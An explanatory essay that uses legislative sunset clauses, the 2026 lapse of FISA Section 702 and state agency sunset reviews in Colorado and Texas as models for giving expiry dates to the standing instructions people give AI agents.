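# Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization as models for expiring AI standing rules

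## What sunset clauses are, and what a standing rule for an AI agent is

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, agency, regulation or official power on a set date unless the responsible body renews it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to counter-terrorism powers, tax cuts, licensing boards and pandemic restrictions. Similar clauses could be attached to the lasting instructions that people now give to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as running code, sending messages and placing orders, as well as answering questions. These instructions, like ordinary statutes, usually have no end date.

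Rules without an end date tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, because removing a rule takes effort. Divine (2015), in *Statutory Anachronism as a Constitutional Doctrine*, cites American wrongful-death statutes whose fixed payouts have lost value to inflation, and a 1952 bar on US citizenship for Communist Party members that was still law some sixty years later.

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that laws should expire even though a legislature can repeal them, because "the power of repeal is not an equivalent." Repeal would be equivalent, he allowed, if the will of the majority could always prevail fairly and without impediment, but no government works like that. Factions capture public councils, representation is unequal, and every proposal meets checks. He concluded that a law of limited duration was "much more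 manageable than one which needs a repeal."

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, makes the same point in terms of effort. Supporters of a permanent law have to pass it only once. After that they only have to prevent repeal and amendment, and blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a law. In the US Congress, a repeal needs both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so opposition from any one of the three is usually enough to keep an old law in place. Elbridge Gerry used a version of this argument in the First Congress, when members debated whether a law on import duties should expire. A sunset clause reverses the advantage, since any one of the three can now end the law by declining to renew it. Gersen notes that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is what happens if nobody acts. Permanent laws can still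 be repealed, and temporary ones can be extended for decades.

### Kinds of clause

The official British definition, in the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), is that a sunset provision makes legislation "cease to have effect" on a date fixed in advance. Most of the clauses that matter in practice also allow the legislation to be extended. *Reauthorization* is a new decision by the competent body to continue something that would otherwise expire. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) quotes a Canadian example in which three sections of the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 were to end on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006, unless both Houses passed a resolution extending them.

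A *review clause* is weaker than a sunset clause because it obliges someone to examine a rule by a set date but lets the rule continue if nobody does. In the UK, ministers who make regulations affecting business must either include a review clause or publish a statement of why one would be inappropriate, according to the government's *Updated statutory post-implementation review guidance* (2023). Drafters often pair review clauses with sunset clauses so that a review is available when the rule is due to expire.

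In a *conditional sunset*, expiry depends on the result of an evaluation. Antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices, work this way. Under World Trade Organization rules, a duty ends within five years unless the national authorities find, in a review begun before that date, that its expiry would probably lead to more dumping and more injury. In the United States, the Commerce Department assesses dumping and the International Trade Commission (USITC) assesses harm to the domestic industry. According to the USITC's *Understanding Five-Year (Sunset) Reviews*, the duty stays if the Commission expects further injury and otherwise ends. Neither outcome requires a new law.

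A *savings clause* lets orders issued or work begun under a rule continue for a time after the rule expires. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which had a term of about five years, allowed bankruptcy proceedings already under way to be completed after it expired. A current example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, the section ended automatically on June 12, 2026, but orders already issued under it continue until they expire.

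The end of Section 702 was also a *lapse*, which is when a rule ends because nobody renewed it in time, whether or not anyone wanted it to end. Savings clauses make lapses less disruptive, which also takes some of the pressure off a deadline. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank that wanted tighter limits on the surveillance, relied on this when it urged members of Congress not to let fear of a lapse rush them into a renewal. It pointed out that existing certifications would allow collection to continue until March 2027 anyway.

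### The four parts of an expiry scheme

The modern popularity of sunset clauses began in 1976, when Colorado became the first state to pass a law that ended agencies on a schedule unless the legislature renewed them. Common Cause, a public interest group, says its members drafted the law. According to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), 36 states had some version of it by 1982, but a third of those had dropped it by 1990.

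McMurtry finds two components in a typical sunset law: a mechanism that forces action by threatening elimination, and a framework for reviewing past performance. The mechanism can be split into a term and a default outcome, and the framework into a reviewer and a renewal decision. Colorado's current rules, which the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services describes in *The Sunset Process*, have all four parts.

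The *term* is how long the rule runs before the deadline. Colorado allows at most ten years for a new agency and fifteen for one that the legislature re-establishes.

The *default outcome* is what happens at the deadline if nobody acts. A Colorado regulatory agency gets one more year to wind up its affairs before it ends, while advisory committees end on the deadline itself.

The *reviewer* is whoever examines the rule before the deadline. In Colorado, a state office evaluates each agency and reports by October 15 of the year before the agency's sunset date. If the office recommends keeping the agency, it must demonstrate a public need for the agency at a public hearing, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to keep it.

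The *renewal decision* belongs to the legislature, which has to pass a bill. Each bill may cover only one agency, so legislators cannot renew a whole batch in a single vote.

A small change to one part can alter the whole scheme. A review clause has a term and a reviewer, as a sunset clause does, but the rule continues by default. Under the antidumping rules, a duty may remain in force while a review is pending, so continuation is the default for that period and a slow review prolongs the duty. A full USITC review usually takes up to 360 days.

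Even a scheme with all four parts can end up renewing every rule, so it matters how each renewal was decided. In a *reconsideration*, someone examines the case for the rule, and the examination could change the outcome. A *routine renewal* happens without such an examination. The two can look identical from the outside, since both leave the rule in place with a new expiry date. The USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, had sixteen sections due to expire at the end of 2005. According to Molloy and colleagues (2022), Congress later reauthorized the act several times after very limited evaluation.

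### Standing rules for AI agents

Most instructions people give an AI agent apply only to the current task. A *standing rule* is an instruction that stays in force across tasks or sessions until someone changes it. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. Products store standing rules in very different ways, but most fit one of four everyday cases.

A traveller tells an assistant to book aisle seats from now on. The assistant saves the preference and applies it to every later trip, including one where a child wants the window seat.

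A software team keeps a text file of project instructions beside its code, and a coding agent reads the file at the start of each session. In one line, the team tells the agent not to change the payments folder while they move to a new provider. The move finishes in March, but the line is still there in October, so the agent still avoids a folder that somebody needs it to fix.

A retailer writes a thirty-day returns policy into its system prompt, the text that the model receives before every customer's conversation. The retailer later shortens the period to fourteen days and updates its website but forgets the prompt.

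A shop manager lets a purchasing agent reorder packaging for up to $300 a week without asking. This is a standing approval to spend, and it may have been sensible given the supplier and sales volume when the manager gave it.

These rules fail in the way old statutes do: the circumstances change and the text stays. What a deadline would do to them depends on which way the rule points. The approval to spend is a *permission*, a standing rule that lets the agent do something without asking. The line about the payments folder is a *protective rule*, one that forbids an action or requires a check before it. If a permission lapses, the agent has to ask again, and the usual cost is an interruption or a late delivery. If a protective rule lapses, the agent becomes free to do the thing that someone once thought dangerous, possibly with nobody watching. (The aisle seat is neither. It is only a taste,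 and little hangs on it.)

The legal examples have the same asymmetry, which is easy to miss because the word "sunset" covers both kinds of expiry. The government lost a power when Section 702 ended, whereas the end of a Colorado licensing board removes a check on the people it licensed. Expiry unless renewed is therefore the cautious default for a power like Section 702, but it may be the risky one for a check like a licensing board.

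A single sentence can also both grant a freedom and limit it, as in "Up to $300 a week without asking." If the whole sentence expires, an agent that asks before every purchase by default will spend less freely, while one that uses its own judgement by default will no longer have a spending limit. The effect of an expiry date therefore depends on both the text of the rule and how the agent behaves when no rule applies.

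### Where the comparison with legislation stops

Gersen argues that the default matters so much because it is hard to get anything through a legislature. A legislature has many members, who disagree, and very little floor time. Divine cites a count of about 40,000 legislative proposals in New York's 1977–78 session. A principal is often one person, who can delete a line in a few seconds without persuading anybody. That is close to the condition under which Jefferson conceded that a power of repeal would be enough. His deeper complaint, that one generation has no right to bind the next, also hardly applies to a user who saved a preference in January and no longer wants it in June.

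The remaining problem is that the user may forget the rule exists, or not connect it with the odd thing the agent has just done. A legislative deadline forces a bargain among people who may already know about the law, whereas a deadline on a personal preference can do little more than remind the user of the rule. A large company's system prompt is closer to the legislative case, because the employee who wrote a given line may have left, the legal department may want a say, and nobody may be sure what will break if the line is removed.

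Legislators also use sunset clauses to soften opposition to controversial bills. Molloy and colleagues describe how such bills have passed with the help of a promise that the measure is temporary and that members can return to it later. A person writing a note to an agent faces no such opposition. Renewal rates in legislatures partly reflect these bargains, so they poorly predict how often a principal would renew a rule.

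Reviews also take different amounts of work. Colorado's procedure requires an evaluation, a written report, a public hearing and a bill. The British guidance treats an expected effect on business below £10 million a year, in either direction, as a strong reason to leave out a review clause, because the review might cost more than it is worth. A principal can reread a saved rule in seconds, and the agent can list the occasions on which it applied the rule. Because this takes so little effort, rules far too minor for a statutory review could still be worth checking. The principal's patience limits how many checks are practical. Someone with sixty standing rules, each due for a monthly check, would face two requests a day and would probably soon approve them unread.

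The last difference is that an agent interprets its own rules, which has no good legal parallel. When a statute expires, courts and officials decide what the expiry means, and people with opposing interests can argue about it in public. If the line in the project file had read "until the move to the new provider is finished", the agent would have had to judge whether the move was finished. With a protective rule, it would then be judging whether a restriction on itself still holds. In Colorado, by contrast, a separate office evaluates an agency and the legislature decides whether to keep it. The agent's reading may also shift when a developer replaces the underlying model, even if nobody has changed the text. A calendar date leaves much less room for interpretation than a condition does, provided the agent can reliably tell the date.

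## Laws that expire unless the legislature renews them

Laws with an expiry date usually go through the same sequence as the date approaches. In the last year or so, committees hold hearings, the agency that uses the law argues for renewal, and critics propose changes. If the two sides have not agreed by the final weeks, the legislature often passes a short extension, and sometimes a second. Eventually it renews the law, with or without changes, or the law lapses.

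Congress has renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) several times, and it lapsed once, in June 2026.

### Section 702 up to the 2024 renewal

Section 702 requires American communications companies to give intelligence agencies the messages of foreign targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between targets and people in the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can then search the collection without a warrant, for example for an American's email address. At each renewal, members of Congress from both parties have pressed for better privacy protection, most of all a warrant requirement for these searches.

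The early terms were long. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an expiry date at the end of 2012, then renewed it to the end of 2017. Defense Daily reported that as the second date approached, lawmakers moved it to January 19 while intelligence officials warned that they had no substitute for the section. The next renewal ran to the end of 2023, and Congress again missed the date. According to The Verge (2023), it put an extension to April 2024 inside an $886 billion defence bill, which the House passed by 310 votes to 118. Members therefore could not vote against the surveillance without also voting against the year's defence policy.

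In April 2024 Congress renewed the section for two more years. Supporters counted 56 reforms in the new law, including one that wrote into statute the approvals FBI staff need before searching for Americans' data. An amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, so reviewing the program could have changed the outcome.

The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI and ODNI figures gathered in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The drop is the best evidence that Section 702's deadlines have had an effect, but how much the 2024 law contributed is unclear. The FBI had adopted the approval procedures itself before Congress made them compulsory, and searches had already halved, to about 57,000, in 2023. The FBI may have tightened its rules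 because the deadline was approaching and it needed votes in Congress, but it was also under heavy criticism and might have tightened them anyway. The law does clearly prevent a later FBI director from quietly dropping the procedures.

### The stalemate of 2026

The two-year term ran to April 20, 2026. The argument over renewal had started by December 2025, when Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said it was important to get the warrant requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025).

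In April, Republican defections sank a five-year renewal in the House and then an 18-month one (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Congress then extended the deadline by ten days. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against. The bill expanded the criminal penalties for abusing the program and required the FBI to write a statement for searches involving Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026).

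The Senate declined to take up the bill. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on April 30, with the deadline at midnight, the Senate passed another short extension by voice vote and the House agreed by 261 to 111. The press called this a 45-day extension, and the new expiry date was June 12.

The second extension came with a concession to Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the program, who had made a deal with the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) described the deal as a guarantee that the government would declassify a secret opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within 15 days. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the letter that Wyden read into the Congressional Record only contained a request from the committee's leaders to publish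 the opinion in that time. The government had apparently not published it by June 22, or by early December, so the public debate about renewal went ahead without the court's latest ruling on the program.

By early June the two sides were moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the program for years said they would not renew it while Pulte was the choice, because they feared he would use the surveillance against the president's opponents. A procedural vote in the Senate failed on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, as CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*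 (2026) reported.

In the last House vote, on June 11, leaders offered a three-week extension with no changes (Del Valle, *A warrantless wiretap law is about to expire*, 2026). The House rejected it by 218 votes to 198. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and members then left for a recess. Trump announced a different permanent nominee a few hours after the vote, too late to rescue the extension.

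The automatic repeal of Title VII of the surveillance act took effect on June 12. Congress had been arguing about the surveillance power in Section 702, but the expiry date applied to the whole title. The repeal therefore also removed Sections 703 and 704, which had required the government to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. An older executive order still requires the Attorney General's approval for such targeting.

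The lapse is weak evidence about what Congress thought of Section 702. Six weeks earlier, a majority of the House had voted to keep it for three years. Some members voted no in June because they wanted a warrant requirement. Others voted no because of Pulte, and most of them did not want to end the program.

The two short extensions were more clearly routine renewals. Neither changed the surveillance rules, and both passed because time had run out, though Wyden secured a promise with the second. Congress also uses short extensions for laws that attract much less attention. A spending law extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act only to September 30, 2026, Legis1 reported. The act lets companies and the federal government exchange information about cyber threats. Lawmakers had left a full reauthorization out of the defence bill.

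### How the savings clause kept the surveillance running

Collection under Section 702 did not stop on June 13. The reason lies in the way the program works from day to day.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends communications companies directives that oblige them to help. The savings clause covers all of these documents, because it keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" already in force until its own expiry date. The court reportedly approved the current certification in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until March 17, 2027. The law's expiry in June therefore left surveillance in place for just over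 nine more months.

The length of that extra period was partly luck, because it depended on how old the certification was when the law lapsed. If the court's approval had been due to run out in July, the agencies would have had a few weeks. An agency that obtains a new certification just before the law is due to expire gets almost a full extra year, whatever the legislature does.

Some members doubted that the clause would hold. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call that the theory had "never been tested in court." Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that companies would lose their legal protection for handing over customers' messages and might stop cooperating.

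The clause addresses most of Crawford's concern. The Congressional Research Service explains that it extends the companies' protection from liability for as long as the directives last, and that the surveillance court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Michigan Public that a company that refused would risk a fine of $250,000 a day, and that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge.

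The closest precedent favours the government. The Protect America Act of 2007, the forerunner of Section 702, had a similar clause when it expired. In 2008 the surveillance court ruled that directives issued before the expiry were still binding and that it could still enforce them. That clause was worded differently, so Himes was right that nobody had tested this particular one.

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thought that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept a risk Congress could have reduced to zero. Goitein wanted Congress to use the time to add privacy protections.

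The program's legal authority finally ends when the certification expires. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence giving probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This requirement would greatly change the program, which has roughly 350,000 targets.

Some senators have looked for a way around this. On June 6 the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials work out which targets the country might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An activity may therefore continue after its statute expires if the executive believes it has another source of authority.

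### The attempt to renew it through the defence bill

Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November midterm elections, and the end of the old Congress became a second deadline. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Republican Senator Mike Rounds had described the strategy to Politico. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a vote before the new members arrived. Early next year, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702 that gets reauthorized."

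The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA also wrote to Congress asking it to restore the section. They warned that delay would put lives at risk.

Opponents objected to putting the renewal in the defence bill as much as to its substance. On November 12, a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep it out, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) made the same case for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real reform had never felt so close.

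Congress had still not renewed the section in early December. The December 8 House text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, none of them named for FISA. A short clause extending the section could still be in the intelligence authorization division or the one covering "Other Matters".

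If a renewal passes this way, most members will not have voted on it separately, as happened in December 2023. Otherwise, the new Congress will have until March 17 to write its own version.

The deadline's largest effect has probably been that waiting now helps the people who want a warrant requirement. Since June, the program's supporters have been the ones who need a bill. This is the reversal Gersen described, and it happened even though a quarrel about an appointment did much to cause the lapse.

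### Expired authorizations that Congress still funds

Much of the US government runs on expiry dates that have passed with little effect.

Congress normally funds a program in two steps. An authorization act sets up the program and often states how much Congress may provide for it in each of the next few years. A separate appropriation act then provides the money, usually for one year. The authorization of funding can expire while the program's legal powers and duties continue, and Congress can keep appropriating money for it. House rules allow members to object to spending that lacks a current authorization, but the House regularly waives those rules. Once the appropriation becomes law, the agency can generally spend the money.

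Medical care for veterans is the standard example. Its funding authorization expired in 1998, but Congress has funded it every year since.

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget estimates for Congress, counted 1,447 expired authorizations in its final report for 2026. It attributed $494 billion of appropriations to 512 of them, compared with $516 billion in 2024. The count of 1,447 is a poor measure of neglect, because one law can contain many authorizations and some of the programs have finished.

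These deadlines fail because a program keeps its staff, powers and budget after missing one, so a committee with a crowded calendar can safely postpone reauthorization for another year. Section 702's deadline was different because the legal power itself was set to end on that date.

Congress still checks unauthorized programs when it decides each year how much money they get, and it can attach conditions. But the annual decision is mostly about the amount. The authorizing committees are responsible for judging whether a program's design still makes sense, and those committees have let the authorization expire.

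An AI agent's instructions could fail in the same way. If a team marks a line in its project file "expires in March" but no person or program removes it, the software will still load the line in April, and the agent will probably go on following it.

### Temporary laws that do end

Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for a ten-year term, and it never renewed the ban after it expired in 2004. The law prohibited the manufacture and sale for civilians of new weapons of the listed types, along with new magazines holding more than ten rounds. It also required the Attorney General to report on the ban's effects within 30 months.

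In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. It then rejected the amended bill 90 to 8. The House never voted on an extension. The ban lapsed on September 13, 2004, and Congress has not restored it in the more than twenty years since.

The ban was the legal counterpart of a protective rule. To end it, opponents only had to keep an extension from reaching the president, and a Senate majority was not enough to stop them. The required study did not change this, because it was due years before the decision and the law did not make expiry depend on its findings.

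The Protect America Act also expired at its deadline, in February 2008, but Congress passed a successor that July. Section 702 of the new law again allowed the kind of surveillance the temporary law had permitted.

Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, an Israeli legal scholar, studied how often temporary laws passed by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, expire. Temporary laws grew from 3.49% to 15.41% of legislation over the period of the study, and most of them expired. That counts against the common suspicion that legislatures keep extending temporary laws until they are effectively permanent.

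However, Bar-Siman-Tov found only a weak link between temporary laws and evaluation. A high expiry rate is therefore not a sign that legislators studied the laws' results and decided to let them expire. Some of the laws may have dealt with a temporary problem and needed no evaluation once it was over.

The result may also depend on the parliament. The Knesset has a single chamber, and an Israeli government normally has a majority there, so it can usually keep a temporary law if it wants to. When one expires, the government probably no longer cared about it. In the US Congress, a law can lapse while a majority of one chamber supports it, as the weapons ban did.

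The Israeli finding is mildly encouraging for standing rules. A principal, like an Israeli government, can usually keep a rule that still matters, so expiry dates might remove many rules that have served their purpose, even if nobody evaluates them. The finding is not reassuring about a protective rule that its author still needs but has forgotten.

### Whether an expiry date wins support

Legislators often add a sunset clause in the hope of winning over doubters, as Molloy and colleagues describe. In a randomized experiment with 1,639 US adults, Kristen Underhill and Ian Ayres tested whether the clause has that effect on the public. Random assignment matters because real bills with sunset clauses tend to be the controversial ones, so comparing their popularity with that of permanent laws would be misleading. The experiment covered both ordinary and conditional sunsets, and overall they did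 not raise support.

One possible explanation is that people who dislike a policy may object less if it will end in five years, while people who like it may see the end date as a defect. People may also doubt that a temporary law will really end, and the history of Section 702 before 2026 would give them some reason to.

Legislators could still respond differently from the public, because they may get to vote at the deadline. In 2024 House leaders cut the proposed renewal of Section 702 from five years to two to win back Republicans who had blocked it, and the shorter bill passed. But in April 2026 the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month renewal, then passed a three-year bill that tightened the rules on FBI searches. The bill's contents probably mattered more than its length to at least some of the members who switched.

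## Sunset review of government agencies

Congress tends to set expiry dates one law at a time, often without requiring anyone to evaluate the law first. State sunset laws of the kind Colorado pioneered put many agencies on a timetable and require a review of each before its date. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) calls these "general sunset laws" and cites Texas as one of the clearest examples.

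### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas law sets an abolition date for most agencies, and a bill to continue an agency normally gives it another twelve years. This long cycle keeps the workload manageable. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 entities due for review over the next twelve years, or about 22 in each two-year round. The legislature holds a regular session every second year, so each round ends with one session that deals with all the entities in that round.

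The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, and a permanent staff does most of the work. Its current round began in September 2025, when it published a self-evaluation from each agency under review. The agencies use these reports to describe their programs, supply performance data and point out problems that the review might fix.

The staff then investigate each agency and publish their own report, due by January 2027 in this round. They keep comments confidential at this stage, so a licence holder can complain about a licensing board without the board finding out. The staff first ask whether the state still needs the agency. Statutory criteria cover the other questions, such as whether the agency duplicates another one's work and whether abolishing it would cost Texas federal money. For licensing boards, the staff also consider whether private certification or market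 forces could do the same job.

After the staff report, the commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify. The commission votes on its recommendations at a second meeting and sends them to the legislature, in February 2027 for the current cycle. Each agency then has a separate bill, which must pass both chambers and which the governor can veto. If no bill passes, an agency subject to abolition has up to a year to wind up its business, unless the legislature moves its functions elsewhere.

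Legislators have an independent report and a record of public testimony when they vote. Members of Congress had no comparable document when they voted on the short extensions of Section 702.

### What the Texas reviews have produced

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7% of reviews). It abolished another 54 (9%) but transferred their functions to another body or consolidated them. About 84% of reviews left the agency in existence.

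These are shares of reviews, not of agencies. With 134 entities on the current schedule, many must have been reviewed several times. An agency that survived three reviews before the legislature abolished it at the fourth would count as one abolition in four reviews.

The legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission in 2025 but kept the lottery. Reviewers had found the agency passive in critical functions, and the sunset commission ordered a second review of its leadership. After the agency made further missteps, the legislature let the agency's sunset bill fail and passed a different bill that moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's general licensing department. That bill also banned lottery ticket couriers and ordered another review of the lottery in 2028–29. An agency in the group of 54 may therefore have lost its name and leadership while most of its work continued.

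The commission also reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001. That is a high rate, but ten of the commission's twelve members are legislators, who presumably have a good idea of what will pass. The rate also counts a minor change to a board's procedures the same as a major reform.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports a return of $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985. Like the commission's other totals, this figure is self-reported, and it depends on forecasts. The 2025 session raised the return from $16 to $17 by adding about $135 million in net savings expected over the next five years. *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025), the commission's report, attributes all of that net saving to the bill on the prison system. The staff expected prisoners to start rehabilitation programs sooner. If that does not happen, much of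 the $135 million will not materialize.

Earlier Texas reviews may have returned more per dollar. In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) cite a Nevada study's figure of $27 per dollar for Texas over the 27 years to 2009. If the two calculations used similar methods, reviews since then must have returned well under $17 per dollar to lower the average that much.

### Agencies that the legislature cannot abolish this way

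Nine of the 12 entities in the 2024–25 round could not be abolished. Texas exempts river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, among others, from abolition, although the commission still reviews them. Most courts and universities are outside the process. Of the three entities that could be abolished in that round, the legislature continued the prisons department and the Department of Information Resources and abolished the Lottery Commission.

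The exemptions show how much the default outcome matters when a bill fails. Two of the eight sunset bills failed in 2025, those for the Lottery Commission and the Texas Ethics Commission. The Lottery Commission could then be abolished, but the Ethics Commission continued unchanged, with its next review twelve years away, because an exempt agency is reviewed but does not expire if its bill fails.

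Still, a competent outside review is evidently useful even without a deadline, since exempt agencies are sometimes reformed too. The legislature passed sunset bills for all four river authorities in the same session, though none of them faced abolition. The commission can also use management directives to direct an agency to change how it operates, without a new law. It issued 106 of them in that round, slightly more than the 100 statutory changes the legislature adopted.

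### The record in other states

Colorado adopted the first sunset law, and by the end of 1981, 36 states had one. Common Cause surveyed the first 35 that year, and all of them replied. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports that these states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. Among the agencies whose outcomes Common Cause knew, legislatures had terminated 18%, modified 38% and renewed 44% with little or no change.

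Later accounts often cite two totals for the number of agencies the states abolished. Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, gives 271 by 1982, citing Common Cause, and 325 by January 1989, citing a survey by Richard Kearney. By these counts, the states abolished about 45 agencies a year in the first six years and about eight a year over the next seven.

The slowdown was probably smaller than that. Common Cause reports only "more than 200" terminations, and its 18% applies to the roughly 1,130 reviews with a known outcome, which gives about 200. Applying 18% to all 1,500 reviews gives 270, so the figure of 271 may have come from a similar calculation. If the starting count is 200, the pace falls from about 33 terminations a year to about 18. This comparison is still rough, because Kearney may have defined a termination differently, for instance in how he treated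 mergers.

The share of reviews that end in termination is a better measure than the yearly number of terminations because it accounts for changes in how many agencies each state reviewed. The Texas row for the early years comes from a case study in the Common Cause report, a copy of which is in the Alaska Legislature's files.

| Source | Reviews covered | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
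| Stephens | States with sunset laws, to 1981 | about 1,130 | more than 200 | 18% |
| Alaska Legislature copy | Texas, first two rounds, to 1981 | 53 | 14 | 26% |
| Baugus and Bose | 11 states, various years from 2005 to 2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| Baugus and Bose | The same without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas Sunset Advisory Commission | Texas since 1977, including transfers | 603 | 96 | 16% |

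Ohio distorts the later sample because it reviews so many small boards and temporary committees. Four of the other ten states abolished nothing in the years covered.

The states also kept creating agencies. By the time of Kearney's survey, Florida had abolished 90 under its sunset law but created 104 new ones. Florida may have needed all 104, so this does not prove that its reviews failed, but reviewing old agencies will not by itself keep their number down. A dozen states have added "sunrise" reviews, which require anyone proposing a new licensing board to justify it first.

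### Why so many terminations came early

The first sunset reviews found agencies that had already stopped operating. Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still functioning. Abolishing the other fifteen was presumably easy, but it could be done only once. If most early terminations were of defunct agencies, a successful program would have a lower termination rate in later reviews.

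A less flattering explanation is that agencies learned how to survive. They had years to prepare, and the people they regulated often wanted to keep them, since a licensing board can protect license holders from competition. In a third of the states Common Cause surveyed, officials said that licensed professionals were the only people they heard from about sunset. Five states in eight named pressure from professional associations as a main reason legislators rejected reviewers' recommendations. In Texas in 1979, the agencies that changed least were those of lawyers and estate agents, the two professions whose members gave legislators the most money. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) likewise concluded that an agency with more influence and a supportive constituency would easily resist change.

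Both explanations are probably partly right, and a falling termination rate is consistent with either. The backlog explanation applies more easily to AI agents. A principal reviewing several years of accumulated standing rules for the first time should expect to delete many of them, and should not worry if they delete only a few at the next review.

A sunset deadline can also end regulation that an industry lobbies to keep. Florida's controls on trucking within the state were due to expire on July 1, 1980. They limited who could enter the business and what carriers could charge, and the Florida Trucking Association fought to keep them. The Senate and the House passed different bills to loosen the controls. The Senate appointed negotiators to settle the differences, but the House did not, so the law expired. Without the expiry date, that stalemate would have left the controls in place.

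### Effects on agencies that survive

Supporters of sunset review say that counting abolished agencies misses its main benefit. A third of the states in the Common Cause survey had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before a review. In Florida, a newspaper exposed the medical board's failure to discipline bad doctors, a sunset review confirmed the problem, and the legislature tightened the board's procedures.

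Baugus and Bose explain this as bargaining. Once a legislature creates an agency, the governor's administration runs it, and it drifts towards the governor's preferences. Legislators can threaten the agency's budget, but the agency usually sits inside a larger department, and few people will believe a threat to defund the whole department. A sunset date lets legislators threaten one agency at a time. An occasional termination keeps the threat believable, as when Texas let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

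This is plausible but hard to measure. Jonathan Waller tried in a 2009 dissertation comparing state budgets, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*. According to its abstract, states with sunset programs spent less while providing more services, apparently because legislators supervised officials more closely and not because they closed agencies. But Baugus and Bose quote a passage from the dissertation in which the difference in spending was small and could have been due to chance. The passage describes a simple comparison of states, so the stronger result presumably depends on Waller's statistical adjustments.

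### Why states gave up

Twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990, and others did so later. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports a 2001 survey in which 32 of 45 states had tried a sunset process and 16 of those had dropped it. Delaware and Nevada were among the first twelve, but both were reviewing agencies again in the 2010s.

Alabama had the worst overload. Its law required a yes-or-no vote on about 100 named agencies and on every other "unit of government" within four years. In 1977 the state's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, less than a minute each, and it did much the same in 1978. The median review in the Common Cause survey took about 500 staff hours. At that rate, reviewing 200 agencies would have taken 100,000 hours, or around fifty people working for a year.

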